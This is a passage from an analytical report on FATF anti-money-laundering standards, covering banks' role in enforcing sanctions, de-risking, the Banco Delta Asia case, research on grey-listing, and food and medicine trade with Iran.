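| --- | --- | --- |
| Latvia | Largely compliant | High |
| Malaysia | Compliant | Substantial |
| Canada | Largely compliant | Substantial |
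| Italy | Largely compliant | Substantial |
| Serbia | Largely compliant | Substantial |
| Austria | Largely compliant | Moderate |
| Belgium | Largely compliant | Moderate |
| Singapore | Largely compliant | Moderate |

Five of the eight countries did well on Outcome 11, compared with 16% before. Six of the eight are FATF members, and three of those six did well, about the same share as in the previous round. The test has become harder, so members may have made some progress even though the share is unchanged, but it is too early to tell with so few countries. The four EU members in the table all have only minor shortcomings on Recommendation 7, so transposition no longer seems to lower their ratings much.

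Singapore received a moderate rating even though it is a rich, well-run financial centre with nearly complete laws. According to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, assessors who met representatives of certain offices there found that staff had "very low awareness" of their legal duties, especially on North Korean sanctions.

The FATF published its report on the United States on 1 December 2026. The country scored high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes and met 30 of the 40 Recommendations fully or largely, according to *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The FATF praised its use of targeted financial sanctions but put it into enhanced follow-up, with three years to correct the main defects. These concern the ownership of companies (Outcome 5) and the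 regulation of non-financial professions (Outcome 4), so Outcome 11 is probably among the nine good results.

In *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016), the FATF rated the United States high on Outcome 11 but found "serious gaps" in the authorities' access to information on who really owns companies. The new report describes "longstanding gaps" in the same area, as quoted in *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis, 2026). Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to close them, but the rules implementing it exempt companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners (ABC Color).

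A country can therefore earn the top mark for freezing listed parties' assets while its authorities struggle to find out which companies those parties own. American agencies partly make up for this with intelligence and heavy penalties, which few other governments can match. Even so, a listed North Korean firm would rather use an American shell company than open an account in its own name, and the high rating the United States received in 2016 is weak evidence that such a company couldn't be used this way.

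Mexico's report is due on 17 December 2026, according to Excélsior's *México concluye el proceso de Evaluación Mutua del GAFI*.

### Why countries fail

The simplest cause is a missing law. FATF's *Turkey's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019) rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 7. Turkey's parliament passed a law on financing weapons of mass destruction in December 2020, and a year later FATF's *Turkey's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2021) raised the rating to largely compliant. (The 2021 announcement gives the old rating as partially compliant, one grade better than the 2019 ratings show.) A government with enough lawyers and a cooperative parliament can evidently fix its laws within about two years.

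Uganda has taken longer. Its regional body, ESAAMLG, found in its twelfth enhanced follow-up report that the country had taken steps to address its lack of a framework for proliferation sanctions, according to AMLP Forum's *ESAAMLG publishes 12th enhanced follow-up and fifth technical compliance re-rating on Uganda*.

Weak supervision is harder to fix, because inspectors must keep visiting firms after the law has passed. The duty to freeze covers everyone in a country, but a supervisor normally inspects only the firms it licenses. In the United States, lawyers, accountants, estate agents and company-formation agents still have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties. They must obey sanctions, but nobody routinely checks whether they know who their clients are. Banks face much closer scrutiny. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties after it handled more than $400 million for a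 laundering network without reporting it in time. The case did not involve weapons, but it gives other banks a strong reason to take their controls seriously.

In the poorest countries, the main problem is often a shortage of people and money. FATF President Giles Thomson said in October 2026 that 84% of all outcomes assessed in least developed countries received a low rating, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. That figure covers all eleven outcomes, so proliferation financing is only a small part of a general weakness. A finance ministry with a handful of specialists has to spread them across corruption, fraud, terrorism and UN lists. It has little reason to put North Korea first, because poor ratings on proliferation financing alone will not get the country listed by the FATF.

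The Tribune reported that at the same plenary the FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, so that they can start with the reforms that matter most. A landlocked country with few foreign companies may reasonably leave proliferation sanctions until near the end, but this would be a mistake for a poor country that registers foreign ships under its flag for a fee.

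## How did banks become the enforcers?

Governments can order an asset freeze, but banks usually hold the assets and can see who is paying whom. The FATF's standards therefore leave much of the work of finding sanctioned parties to banks. Many banks also turn away customers, or whole countries, that they could lawfully serve.

### From the standard to the compliance unit

Under the FATF Recommendations, banks must identify their customers and those customers' owners (Recommendation 10), keep internal controls and appoint a senior compliance officer (Recommendation 18), and report suspicious transactions (Recommendation 20). Under Recommendation 35, governments should be able to penalize directors and senior managers, as well as the bank, for failures.

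Once these duties are in national law, a supervisor's inspectors visit the bank. They read a sample of customer files and ask why staff dismissed a particular alert. If the answers are poor, the supervisor can order changes, fine the bank, restrict its business or, in the worst cases, take away its licence. Fazzi (2026), in *Export Controls, Sanctions and Financial Intelligence*, argues that UN members also have a binding obligation under international law to create a legal framework in which banks report suspicious activity.

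Inside the bank, the compliance unit has four main jobs:

- It *identifies customers and owners* when they open an account. Staff also ask what payments a company expects to make, so that they can later recognise unusual ones.
- It *screens names* against sanctions lists, with software that allows for different spellings. If the software finds a possible match, the payment waits while an analyst compares birth dates, addresses and other details.
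- It *monitors payments* for odd patterns over weeks or months. A furniture importer that suddenly starts paying electronics distributors might produce an alert even though nobody involved is on a list.
- It *files reports*. If the analyst can't find an innocent explanation, the unit files a suspicious transaction report, usually without being allowed to tell the customer.

### Why banks refuse legal business

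A bank that keeps a risky customer earns a modest fee and accepts a small chance of a very large loss. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) treats this as a trade-off between the cost of checks and the expected penalty from regulators. Spending more on checks lowers the expected penalty, so the bank chooses the level of checking that minimizes their total. If regulators start to see the customer's country as riskier, the expected penalty rises at every level of checking. The bank then has to check more, and at some point the customer no longer brings in enough to cover the cost.

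Enhanced due diligence can cost a bank more than the rest of a correspondent relationship. Collin and colleagues cite a British bank that put the extra cost at £7,000 to £20,000 per correspondent account, when such a relationship typically cost no more than £2,400 to maintain.

An account's expected profit is its revenue, minus the cost of checks, minus the probability of a penalty times the resulting loss. In an illustrative case, a foreign bank's account brings in £30,000 a year, and a serious penalty would cost £200 million, including legal fees and lost business. Ordinary checks cost £2,400 and leave a 1 in 5,000 chance of that penalty each year. Enhanced checks cost another £15,000 and reduce the chance to 1 in 20,000. The FATF then lists the foreign bank's country, and both probabilities double.

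| Expected yearly profit | Ordinary checks | Enhanced checks | Account closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the listing | 30,000 − 2,400 − 40,000 = **−£12,400** | 30,000 − 17,400 − 10,000 = **£2,600** | £0 |
| After the listing | 30,000 − 2,400 − 80,000 = **−£52,400** | 30,000 − 17,400 − 20,000 = **−£7,400** | £0 |

Before the listing, the bank keeps the account and checks it carefully, as the FATF wants. After the listing, it closes the account, even though the business is legal and the chance of a penalty with enhanced checks is only 1 in 10,000 a year. If the penalty were £20 million instead, the bank would keep the account before and after the listing, and ordinary checks would be the most profitable choice. Small fines can therefore lead to too little checking, while very large ones can lead banks to close lawful accounts.

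Real banks don't know these probabilities, which probably makes them more cautious. They also rarely face a penalty for turning away an honest customer, who suffers most of the harm. Bankers call it de-risking when they drop a whole class of customers or countries instead of judging each one. It has affected even lawful sales of food and medicine to Iran.

In a 2014 survey by the International Chamber of Commerce, which Collin and colleagues cite, over 31% of 298 banks said they had ended relationships because of rising compliance costs. But banks have a motive to blame regulation for closing accounts that were unprofitable anyway, so the survey is better evidence that compliance costs matter than of how large their effect is.

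### Banco Delta Asia

The case of Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, was the clearest early demonstration of this logic. In September 2005 the U.S. Treasury called the bank a "willing pawn" of the North Korean government and designated it a "primary money laundering concern" under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act. Section 311 allows the Treasury to make American banks close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts without a criminal conviction. FinCEN issued its *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005) with a proposal to impose this ban, which was not yet in force.

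Depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Banco Delta Asia, and Macau's government took over running the bank. The authorities froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*. In December 2005, FinCEN warned American banks in its *Guidance to Financial Institutions on the Provision of Banking Services* that North Korean agencies and front companies might now be looking for banking services elsewhere.

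*Treasury Briefs North Korea on U.S. Financial System Protections* (2006) reports that American officials met a North Korean delegation in New York in March 2006 and explained that the action was a regulatory measure to protect the US financial system and was not intended as a sanction on North Korea. This was legally correct, but the distinction would have made little practical difference to a North Korean trader whose bank had just closed his account.

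The bank earned very little from some of this business. Through its lawyers, it admitted buying 9.2 tonnes of North Korean gold in the three years to September 2005 and reselling it for a commission of $1.50 an ounce, according to *Banco Delta Asia comes clean over purchase of gold from North Korea*, on the trade news site Risk.net. That comes to roughly $440,000. The bank also admitted serving Tanchon Commercial Bank, which the United States had blacklisted in June 2005 as North Korea's main financial agent for arms sales.

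The ban became final in 2007, when the U.S. Treasury said that the bank had given its North Korean clients access to the banking system for a fee, "with little oversight or control." NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering* reports that the United States lifted the ban only in August 2020, after more than a decade of appeals and the settlement of a lawsuit.

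Also in 2007, the United States agreed to let North Korea recover the frozen money as part of the nuclear talks. But American pressure had frightened commercial banks away from North Korea, and American assurances did not persuade them to handle even this one payment. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank had to transfer the money instead.

FinCEN later used the same power against China's Bank of Dandong, which it had accused of giving North Korea access to the international financial system. In November 2017 it barred American banks from holding correspondent accounts for the Chinese bank, according to an advisory it sent to banks (FinCEN 2017).

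### Treasury visits and the large fines

The Treasury applied the lesson of Macau to Iran. From 2006 Stuart Levey, its under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, and his colleagues visited foreign banks and described how Iranian banks and companies hid their part in transactions. They had no authority over a bank's business in Frankfurt or Dubai, but the bank needed to send dollar payments through New York, and its managers did not want to have to tell an American prosecutor that they had ignored a warning given in person. Financial intelligence could also change how private firms "understood and reacted to revealed risks", as the American Bar Association (2022) puts it. Several large European banks cut back their Iranian business within about two years. From October 2007 the Treasury could also cite the FATF's warnings, which made its case look less purely American.

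Fines made the warnings credible. Many of the fined banks had removed sanctioned customers' names from payment messages so that American correspondent banks would not stop the transfers.

| Year | Bank | Paid to US authorities | Main conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Lloyds TSB | $350 million | Hid Iranian and Sudanese customers in dollar payments |
| 2012 | ING | $619 million | Hid Cuban and Iranian customers in dollar payments |
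| 2012 | HSBC | $1.9 billion | Weak controls on Mexican drug money; sanctions breaches |
| 2014 | BNP Paribas | $8.9 billion | Moved dollars for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban customers |

BNP Paribas also pleaded guilty to criminal charges and temporarily lost the right to clear some kinds of dollar payments through New York. American regulators' fines in this field peaked at about $15 billion in 2014, according to Collin and colleagues, so this case made up more than half the total.

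These banks broke American law, mostly sanctions, and none was penalized for ignoring a FATF statement. The FATF gave banks in about 200 jurisdictions similar duties and compliance units, but fear of losing access to the dollar was probably the stronger reason for those units to refuse business.

### Does a FATF listing move money?

If banks are this cautious, a listing should reduce the money that reaches a country even when the FATF asks for no restrictions. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "unofficial market enforcement" in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. In an earlier article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that banks and investors treat the list as credible information about risk and may hold back capital, which gives governments competing for that capital a reason to change their laws.

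The best direct evidence on payments comes from a paper by Matthew Collin and colleagues, published by the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. It is sometimes mistaken for a World Bank study because Collin worked at the Bank. They used monthly counts of customer payments sent through SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, from January 2004 to August 2014. They compared each country's payments while it was on a FATF list with its payments at other times, using regressions that allowed for worldwide changes and, in the preferred version, for the country's own trend.

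Listed countries received 7–10% fewer payments, but the number they sent did not consistently change. This is consistent with banks hesitating to send money to a listed country. If banks were cutting correspondent links altogether, payments in both directions should have fallen.

Some of the details are hard to explain by banks' fear alone. Payments fell about as much for countries on the mildest list as for those where the FATF had asked others to consider the risks. Payments from the United States did not fall, nor did payments from FATF members as a group. But payments did fall from countries with a large bank that had an American branch, which suggests that exposure to American regulators mattered. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) looked at prices instead and found that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement.

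The SWIFT data have other weaknesses. They count payments without giving their value, and they often show only one stage of a payment that passes through several countries. The effect also took many months to appear, and in some tests payments to the listed countries had already diverged from payments to other countries before the listing.

For Iran and North Korea, the only two countries under countermeasures, Collin and colleagues estimated that the number of payments sent fell by about 30% and the number received by about 40%. These figures are weak evidence of the FATF's own effect because both countries were also under heavy sanctions. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned, which would have reduced the number of payments whatever the FATF did. The estimates also depend heavily on the method used. Without the adjustment for each country's trend, the fall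 in payments received is close to 90%.

Studies of capital flows have produced larger but less consistent estimates. Morse compared banks' cross-border liabilities in 39 countries, ten of them listed, between 2010 and 2015, and found a fall of around 15–16% after listing. This estimate rests on a small sample, because gaps in the economic data used as controls excluded most of the countries that the FATF listed in those years. When the regression includes all 47 listed countries and drops those controls, the estimated fall shrinks to 2 or 3% and is no longer statistically significant.

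Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, covered more countries and more kinds of capital. Their main sample has 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of them grey-listed at some point between 2000 and 2017. They had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression, so they used lasso, which penalises complexity and discards variables that add little. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and once to find what predicts grey-listing, then put both sets of variables into a standard regression.

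One study found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6 to 10.5%. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6% of GDP.

The main difficulty is that Kida and Paetzold counted a country as grey-listed from three quarters before the FATF's announcement until three quarters after it. This window captures the reactions of investors who saw the listing coming, but also the effects of any other bad news in that period. With only one quarter on either side, the estimate drops to 4.8%. Grey-listed observations made up just 0.7% of the data, so a few countries' bad years could strongly affect the estimate.

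The newest estimate is much smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in the Inter-American Development Bank paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found that inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also tested for a sudden change when the FATF published its decision and found a drop of 1.2–1.4 percentage points. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $20 billion, their main estimate implies a loss of $260–520 million a quarter, compared with about $1.5 billion on Kida and Paetzold's figure. Only 40–70% of the fall reversed after delisting, perhaps because a bank must pay for all the initial checks again to reopen a correspondent relationship.

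There is also reason to doubt that banks pay close attention to the FATF's lists. They use many other lists, and large banks buy detailed data on individual customers. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, publishes a standard questionnaire for checking correspondent banks. Nine of the 107 questions in one version mentioned the FATF, but none were about its lists.

Grey-listing probably reduces capital inflows in some countries, especially those that depend on foreign banks, but the very large estimates may be too high. The threat of listing can work even if the average loss is small, because a finance minister who expects investors to leave has a reason to pass the laws FATF wants.

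FATF evaluations can also affect countries that are not listed. Lee, Fracassi and Roukny, in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, used the staggered dates of the evaluations to study the effects of stronger rules. Trade between pairs of countries fell by 4%, mainly in goods that launderers often use, while foreign direct investment rose by 8%. Investors may like better rules even if they dislike a public warning. Detected money-laundering cases rose by 37%, but Lee and colleagues found no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. None of these results measures money kept from a weapons programme.

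### What banks cannot see

How much a bank learns about the goods behind a payment depends on how the buyer pays. In open-account trade, the seller ships the goods and the buyer later sends an ordinary transfer. The buyer's bank sees the two parties, the amount and perhaps an invoice number. It cannot tell from these details whether the invoice was for laboratory furniture or centrifuge parts.

A letter of credit gives the bank more information. The bank promises to pay the seller once it receives certain documents, typically an invoice and a transport document, so its staff can read a description of the cargo. But they do not inspect the cargo itself. A description such as "industrial pumps" may be accurate but omit the specification that determines whether the pumps need an export licence, and few bank employees could judge that specification if they saw it.

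Screening and monitoring are also difficult because the payments banks are looking for are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one payment in a million helps a weapons programme, and that a bank's software catches 90% of these payments and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Out of ten million payments, the software would flag nine of the ten bad ones and about 100,000 innocent ones. An analyst who had cleared several thousand false alerts could easily clear a real one by mistake.

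Banks have not always used the information available to them. A survey by RUSI and ACAMS, which drew 366 responses from sanctions professionals in late 2019, found that few banks consulted the UN Panel of Experts' free reports. The respondents were specialists, so awareness among ordinary bank staff was probably lower. However, the survey is old and predates the FATF's requirement to assess proliferation-financing risk.

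Counts of suspicious transaction reports are a poor measure of progress. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, but they cover every kind of suspected crime, and banks have an incentive to file when in doubt because a missed report can bring a penalty. The total doesn't show how many reports concerned proliferation or how many were useful. The British government has been trying to collect better evidence before its next mutual evaluation. In a survey that closed in March 2026, it asked firms for their false-positive rates and for examples of proliferation financing they had found, according to *Respond to HM Treasury's survey on proliferation financing*, a notice from the accountants' professional body ICAEW.

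In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a RUSI paper, Arnold (2026) warns that evaders could use AI to mass-produce forged documents and overwhelm manual and rules-based checks. He recommends that governments pool transaction data from different banks in a secure national system, with customers' identities disguised. Analysts might then recognise a procurement network that had spread its payments across banks so that each saw only a few.

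## What happened to food and medicine trade when banks left Iran?

US sanctions have long allowed companies to sell food, medicine and basic medical supplies to Iran, but the exemption also depends on who takes part in the deal. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lets a foreign company sell antibiotics to an Iranian hospital unless the deal involves a party under US sanctions for terrorism or weapons proliferation. Those parties include many of Iran's largest banks and the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the armed forces with large business interests. An otherwise permitted sale can therefore be illegal because of the bank that handles the payment.

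A foreign bank that misjudges this risks secondary sanctions, which are US penalties on foreign firms for dealings with no other American connection. Foreign banks also had fewer Iranian banks they could safely deal with. In November 2018 the Treasury sanctioned at least 37 Iranian banks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Maximum Pressure* (2019). In September 2019 it used counter-terrorism powers to sanction Iran's central bank, which supplies importers with much of their foreign currency.

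Mallard, Sabet and Sun (2020), in *The Humanitarian Gap in the Global Sanctions Regime*, drew on about eighty interviews with compliance officers, sanctions specialists and regulators. They concluded that banks had largely stopped judging Iranian payments one by one and now refused them all, including those for medicine. Some banks had promised American prosecutors in settlements to stay out of sanctioned countries. American employees of European banks could also face criminal charges for handling an Iranian payment without a licence. Large banks pressed smaller ones in Europe and the Middle East to drop Iranian customers too, so a small bank with no American branch could not easily specialise in this trade.

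### One order of medicine, from contract to payment

Suppose an importer in Tehran orders €1 million of a cancer drug from a German manufacturer. The steps below largely follow *The Anatomy of Humanitarian Trade With Iran* (Cullis and Handjani, 2019).

| Step | Who can stop the deal | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer checks the importer's owners and directors against US, EU and UN lists | The manufacturer | It can't rule out a hidden link to the Revolutionary Guards |
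| The importer asks a small private Iranian bank for a letter of credit in euros | The Iranian bank | No foreign bank will accept its letter |
| The Iranian bank asks the central bank for euros | The central bank | Its reserves are out of reach, or other imports come first |
| A bank abroad that holds Iran's oil money releases the euros | That bank | It fears US penalties |
| A Turkish or European correspondent passes the payment on | The correspondent | Larger banks may drop it for serving Iran |
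| The manufacturer's bank credits the money | That bank | It refuses everything connected with Iran |

The last three rows involve foreign banks. If each accepted 70% of such payments, independently of the others, only about a third would get through. Delay is expensive too, because Iranian importers were borrowing at 18 to 25% a year. At 20%, a payment that takes three months costs this importer an extra €50,000.

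Human Rights Watch found that banks refused to handle payments for medical trade with Iran. In July 2018 a European company cancelled a sale of medical lactose, which manufacturers use to make tablets, because European banks would not process the payment. The next year a bank in another country told clients that raw materials for medicine "are not a medicine", although OFAC's guidance allowed the trade. A British sanctions lawyer said that threatening to sue often got a bank to process a payment, which suggests that some banks knew the business was legal and refused it as a matter of policy.

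The Norwegian Refugee Council, which helps Afghan refugees in Iran, spent a year looking for a bank to transfer donors' money. It paid for legal advice showing that the transfers were allowed, but no bank would make them.

### Medicine after 2012 and after 2018

The first wave of shortages followed the American and European financial sanctions of 2012. Siamak Namazi, a business consultant who studied the shortages with Iranian colleagues, blamed mainly the loss of banking services and hard currency. He wrote in *Sanctions and Medical Supply Shortages in Iran* that Iranian mismanagement had "aggravated the problem" but was not its root cause. His main argument, quoted in *Sanctions Are Primary Cause of Iranian Medicine Shortage*, a summary by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, was that the same government and companies had run the medicine trade, with the same defects, before the sanctions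 tightened.

This is a good argument against blaming long-standing flaws, but it applies less to decisions that became worse when currency ran short. In December 2012 Iran's president dismissed his health minister, Marzieh Vahid-Dastjerdi, after she complained that her ministry had not received the currency set aside for medicine.

The second wave began when the United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018. By November, six banks (two German, two Japanese, one Taiwanese and one Austrian) had announced that they were ending Iranian business. Iran's foreign minister also published letters from four European suppliers that were leaving. He had an obvious interest in choosing the most damaging letters, but they show that suppliers left for different reasons. JRS Pharma wrote that its banks would no longer accept the payments. The French starch producer Roquette feared for its own business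 in the United States, so finding a willing bank would not have brought it back.

In 2018 the EU sold Iran medicine worth about $807 million, roughly 5% less than in each of the two previous years, and medical supplies worth $150 million, about 21% less. But the full sanctions returned only in November, and importers had six to nine months to use their currency, so most of the effect would have come later.

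Iran makes 97% of the medicines it uses. But imports accounted for about 30% of the market by value, and a third of the drugs made in Iran needed imported materials. The imported drugs are mostly for cancer and rare diseases. This fits what doctors and pharmaceutical experts told Human Rights Watch in 2019, that patients with such diseases faced growing difficulties but there was "no acute nationwide lack of medications". One European company refused to sell the special bandages needed by people with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister at a touch.

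### The price of wheat

Iran went on importing food, but apparently at a higher price. *Sowing Discord*, a chapter by Batmanghelidj (2025) in a book edited by Joy Gordon, compares Iran's wheat imports before and after the 2012 sanctions. Large trading houses cut back their sales in 2012. In November 2018, Cargill and Bunge halted new food deals because they could not secure payment. Smaller traders took over. Iranian buyers usually had to pay cash, and ships waited offshore until the money arrived. In the first half of 2023, bulk carriers waited an average of 41 days at Iran's largest port, compared with four days at a nearby Iraqi port.

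The average declared price of Iran's wheat imports rose from $289 a tonne in 2006–2012 to $374 in 2012–2020, while an Argentine benchmark price fell by 2%. Port delays probably explain little of the $85 increase. Shipowners charge up to $15,000 for each day a ship waits, so 37 extra days would add about $9 a tonne to a 60,000-tonne cargo. Traders' premiums and the loss of the largest suppliers may explain much more.

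Some of the difference may also come from false reporting. The prices come from customs declarations, and an importer who can buy dollars from the government at a discount has a reason to overstate what the wheat cost. Even if the declared prices are accurate, the 29% increase is far below the "two or three times" the normal price that Cullis and Handjani say Iranians sometimes paid for basic goods.

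### How much was Iran's own doing?

From April 2018 to April 2019, Iran's central bank allocated $3.2 billion in foreign currency to medical and pharmaceutical importers, so the government still had money for medicine, but it is less certain how much of that money bought medicine. In August 2019, a favoured importer paid 42,000 rials for a dollar that sold for about 116,000 on the open market. An importer who bought $1 million at that rate and resold it instead of buying medicine would have made about 74 billion rials, worth almost $640,000 at the market rate. Iranian newspapers reported several cases of misuse, which Human Rights Watch treats as allegations. Nobody has established how much money was lost.

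Iran ended the subsidised rate in May 2022, partly because of this corruption. Bread and cereal prices rose by 28% between April and June. Iran's decision directly caused this increase, although sanctions had made the subsidy harder to afford by cutting the country off from most of its reserves. Drought, overuse of groundwater and a growing population have also made Iran more dependent on imported wheat.

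Iranians seem to blame both governments. Batmanghelidj cites four national polls between 2019 and 2021 in which about 70% of respondents thought the United States was trying to keep humanitarian goods out of Iran, but most blamed the country's economic trouble more on mismanagement at home than on sanctions.

### US sanctions, the FATF and Iran's weak controls

The FATF's measures and the American sanctions changed at different times, which helps to separate their effects.

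| Period | US financial sanctions | FATF's call on Iran | Food and medicine trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–2011 | Narrower | Countermeasures | Large grain traders still sell to Iran |
| 2012–2015 | Severe | Countermeasures | Traders cut back; medicine shortages |
| 2016 to May 2018 | Mostly lifted | Enhanced due diligence | Trade is easier, but many banks stay away |
| November 2018 to September 2019 | Severe | Enhanced due diligence | Banks and traders leave again |
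| Since February 2020 | Severe | Full countermeasures | Problems continue |

The FATF listing cannot explain either departure. The FATF had called for countermeasures three years before the grain traders cut back in 2012, and the countermeasures were already under suspension when the banks left in 2018. South Korea is an even clearer case. According to Iran's drug importers' association, South Korean banks broke off relations within days of the US action against Iran's central bank in September 2019. The FATF did not ask for its three partial measures until October.

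The period from 2016 to 2018 is harder to interpret, because many banks still refused Iranian business even though the United States had lifted most of its nuclear sanctions. The FATF's warnings and Iranian banks' poor controls may have contributed, but so may the remaining American sanctions and the fear that the lifted ones would return.

These causes reinforce each other. American law sets the penalty a bank faces if an Iranian customer turns out to belong to the Revolutionary Guards, and Iran's weak customer checks make that mistake more likely. Cullis and Handjani reasonably call Iran's failure to adopt the FATF's rules a self-inflicted barrier. But better rules would not reduce the American penalty, and Mallard and colleagues doubted that new Iranian laws would soon change banks' minds. The effect of the full countermeasures since February 2020 is hard to isolate because they began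 when the pandemic was disrupting trade and American sanctions were at full strength.

### The Swiss channel and INSTEX

Governments tried to reassure the banks by setting up special payment channels. Under the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, the US Treasury assured a participating bank that its transactions were legal. In return, exporters and banks gave the Swiss government detailed information about their Iranian partners, according to the government's *Payment mechanism for humanitarian supplies to Iran to take effect*.

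A trial of the Swiss humanitarian channel in January 2020 delivered €2.3 million worth of cancer and transplant medicines from Novartis (Swissinfo's *Swiss humanitarian channel with Iran open for business*). The channel opened fully in February, and the first regular deal, for a cancer drug of undisclosed value, followed in July (RFE/RL's *Swiss Government Says First Deal With Iran Via Humanitarian Channel Completed*). Batmanghelidj counts no other regular deals. Companies had to disclose information even about the finances of the Iranian banks that would pay them, a requirement that European officials compared to a "fishing expedition".

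Responsible Statecraft (2020) warned that the Swiss channel could do harm, because a written assurance for one bank would make every bank that lacked such an assurance more nervous. The U.S. Treasury's *United States and Switzerland Finalize the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement* (2020) said that companies could still use the ordinary exemptions. This was legally true, but banks already distrusted those exemptions.

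France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, in January 2019 to enable trade without payments between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German shop owes an Iranian farmer €500,000 for pistachios, and an Iranian hospital owes a German drug company the same amount. INSTEX would tell the shop to pay the drug company, and a partner organisation in Iran would tell the hospital to pay the farmer. Both sellers would be paid without any money moving between the two countries.

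The method works only if trade is roughly balanced, and Europe bought little from Iran after American waivers for oil purchases ended in May 2019. Banks also still had to run checks, and the drug company's bank now had to check the pistachio farmer as well as the hospital.

INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, for blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. This was less than a thousandth of the EU's yearly medicine sales to Iran. The shareholders closed the company in March 2023 and said in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) that Iran had blocked it for political reasons despite strong demand from exporters. In Financial Tribune's *Europe's Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*, an Iranian spokesman blamed Europe's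 failure to become financially independent of the United States. Both accounts are plausible. Iran had hoped to preserve the wider benefits of the nuclear deal, so a channel limited to medicine gave it little reason to cooperate.

A third channel had far more money. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let Iran move $6 billion of its frozen funds from South Korea to Qatar and use them for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, the United States and Qatar agreed to block Iran's access to the money.

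### Exemptions and the FATF's wording

The Security Council instead adopted a general exemption in December 2022, Resolution 2664, under which providing money and goods for humanitarian aid does not violate the Council's asset freezes. Two years later, Resolution 2761 made the exemption permanent for the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaida, where it would otherwise have expired. It should also cover the freezes on Iran that snapback restored. But it cannot lift American sanctions, and it is written for UN agencies, aid organisations and those who work with them, so a German company selling drugs to a private importer may get no protection from it.

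The United States issued matching general licences for food and medicine across its own sanctions programmes. Batmanghelidj thinks they largely repackage older permissions, but he prefers them to special channels because the licences are meant for routine business.

The FATF asks countries only to ensure that humanitarian payments to Iran are "appropriately handled on a risk basis", whereas it wants aid payments to Myanmar "neither disrupted nor discouraged". A bank could reject every Iranian hospital's payment and still claim to have followed the Iran wording, but it could hardly make that claim under the Myanmar wording. The FATF's advice against cutting off whole classes of customers and its reminder about resolution 2761 appear in its text on the grey list, according to FIN-FSA, and Iran is not on that list.

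### Since snapback

There is little sign that banks have returned. Amin Afshar, who heads the Iranian Hemophilia Society, said in July 2026 that no exemption had worked for three essential drugs since September 2025, and that the shortage affected about 4,000 patients, several of whom had died. He said manufacturers were often willing to sell, but banks, insurers, carriers and export authorities created obstacles (Shirinsokhan, *When a Medication Does Not Arrive, Politics Decides a Life*). He also cited a planned donation of medicine as an example of the difficulties. A donation requires no payment for the drug itself, so a willing bank would solve only part of the problem.

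War has made the causes of Iran's medicine shortages harder to separate. A 2026 Euronews headline blames several at once: *War, sanctions and inflation leave Iran short of hundreds of medicines*. *Trump's sanctions, inflation and a collapsing economy leaves Iran's sick exposed* (Salem, Gharagozlou and Karimi, 2026) describes a kidney patient who found her medicine only at the seventh pharmacy she tried. *Iran war sparks life-saving medicine crisis*, a newsletter article from May, reports that many European banks and drug companies stopped dealing with Iran after the EU listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, and that fighting then disrupted the shipping routes.

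In February 2026, FinCEN proposed cutting off MBaer, a small Swiss bank, from the American financial system for allegedly moving over $100 million for criminals from Iran and Russia, Newsday reported. The accusation did not concern medicine, but it probably reminded compliance officers at other Swiss banks of the risk in handling payments from Iranian hospitals.

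## Can rules for crypto firms stop sanctions evasion?

Crypto-assets can cross borders without a correspondent bank, so the FATF has given crypto firms most of the same duties as banks. The rules can work when a transfer passes through a supervised firm, but North Korea moves much of its stolen money through wallets and services where nobody has to identify the user.

### Recommendation 15

Most crypto-assets are entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger where anyone can see how much one address sent to another. The ledger doesn't record who controls an address, and whoever has the secret key can spend its assets. Many people leave their keys with an exchange, which looks after the assets as a bank would, while others keep their own in what the FATF calls an unhosted wallet.

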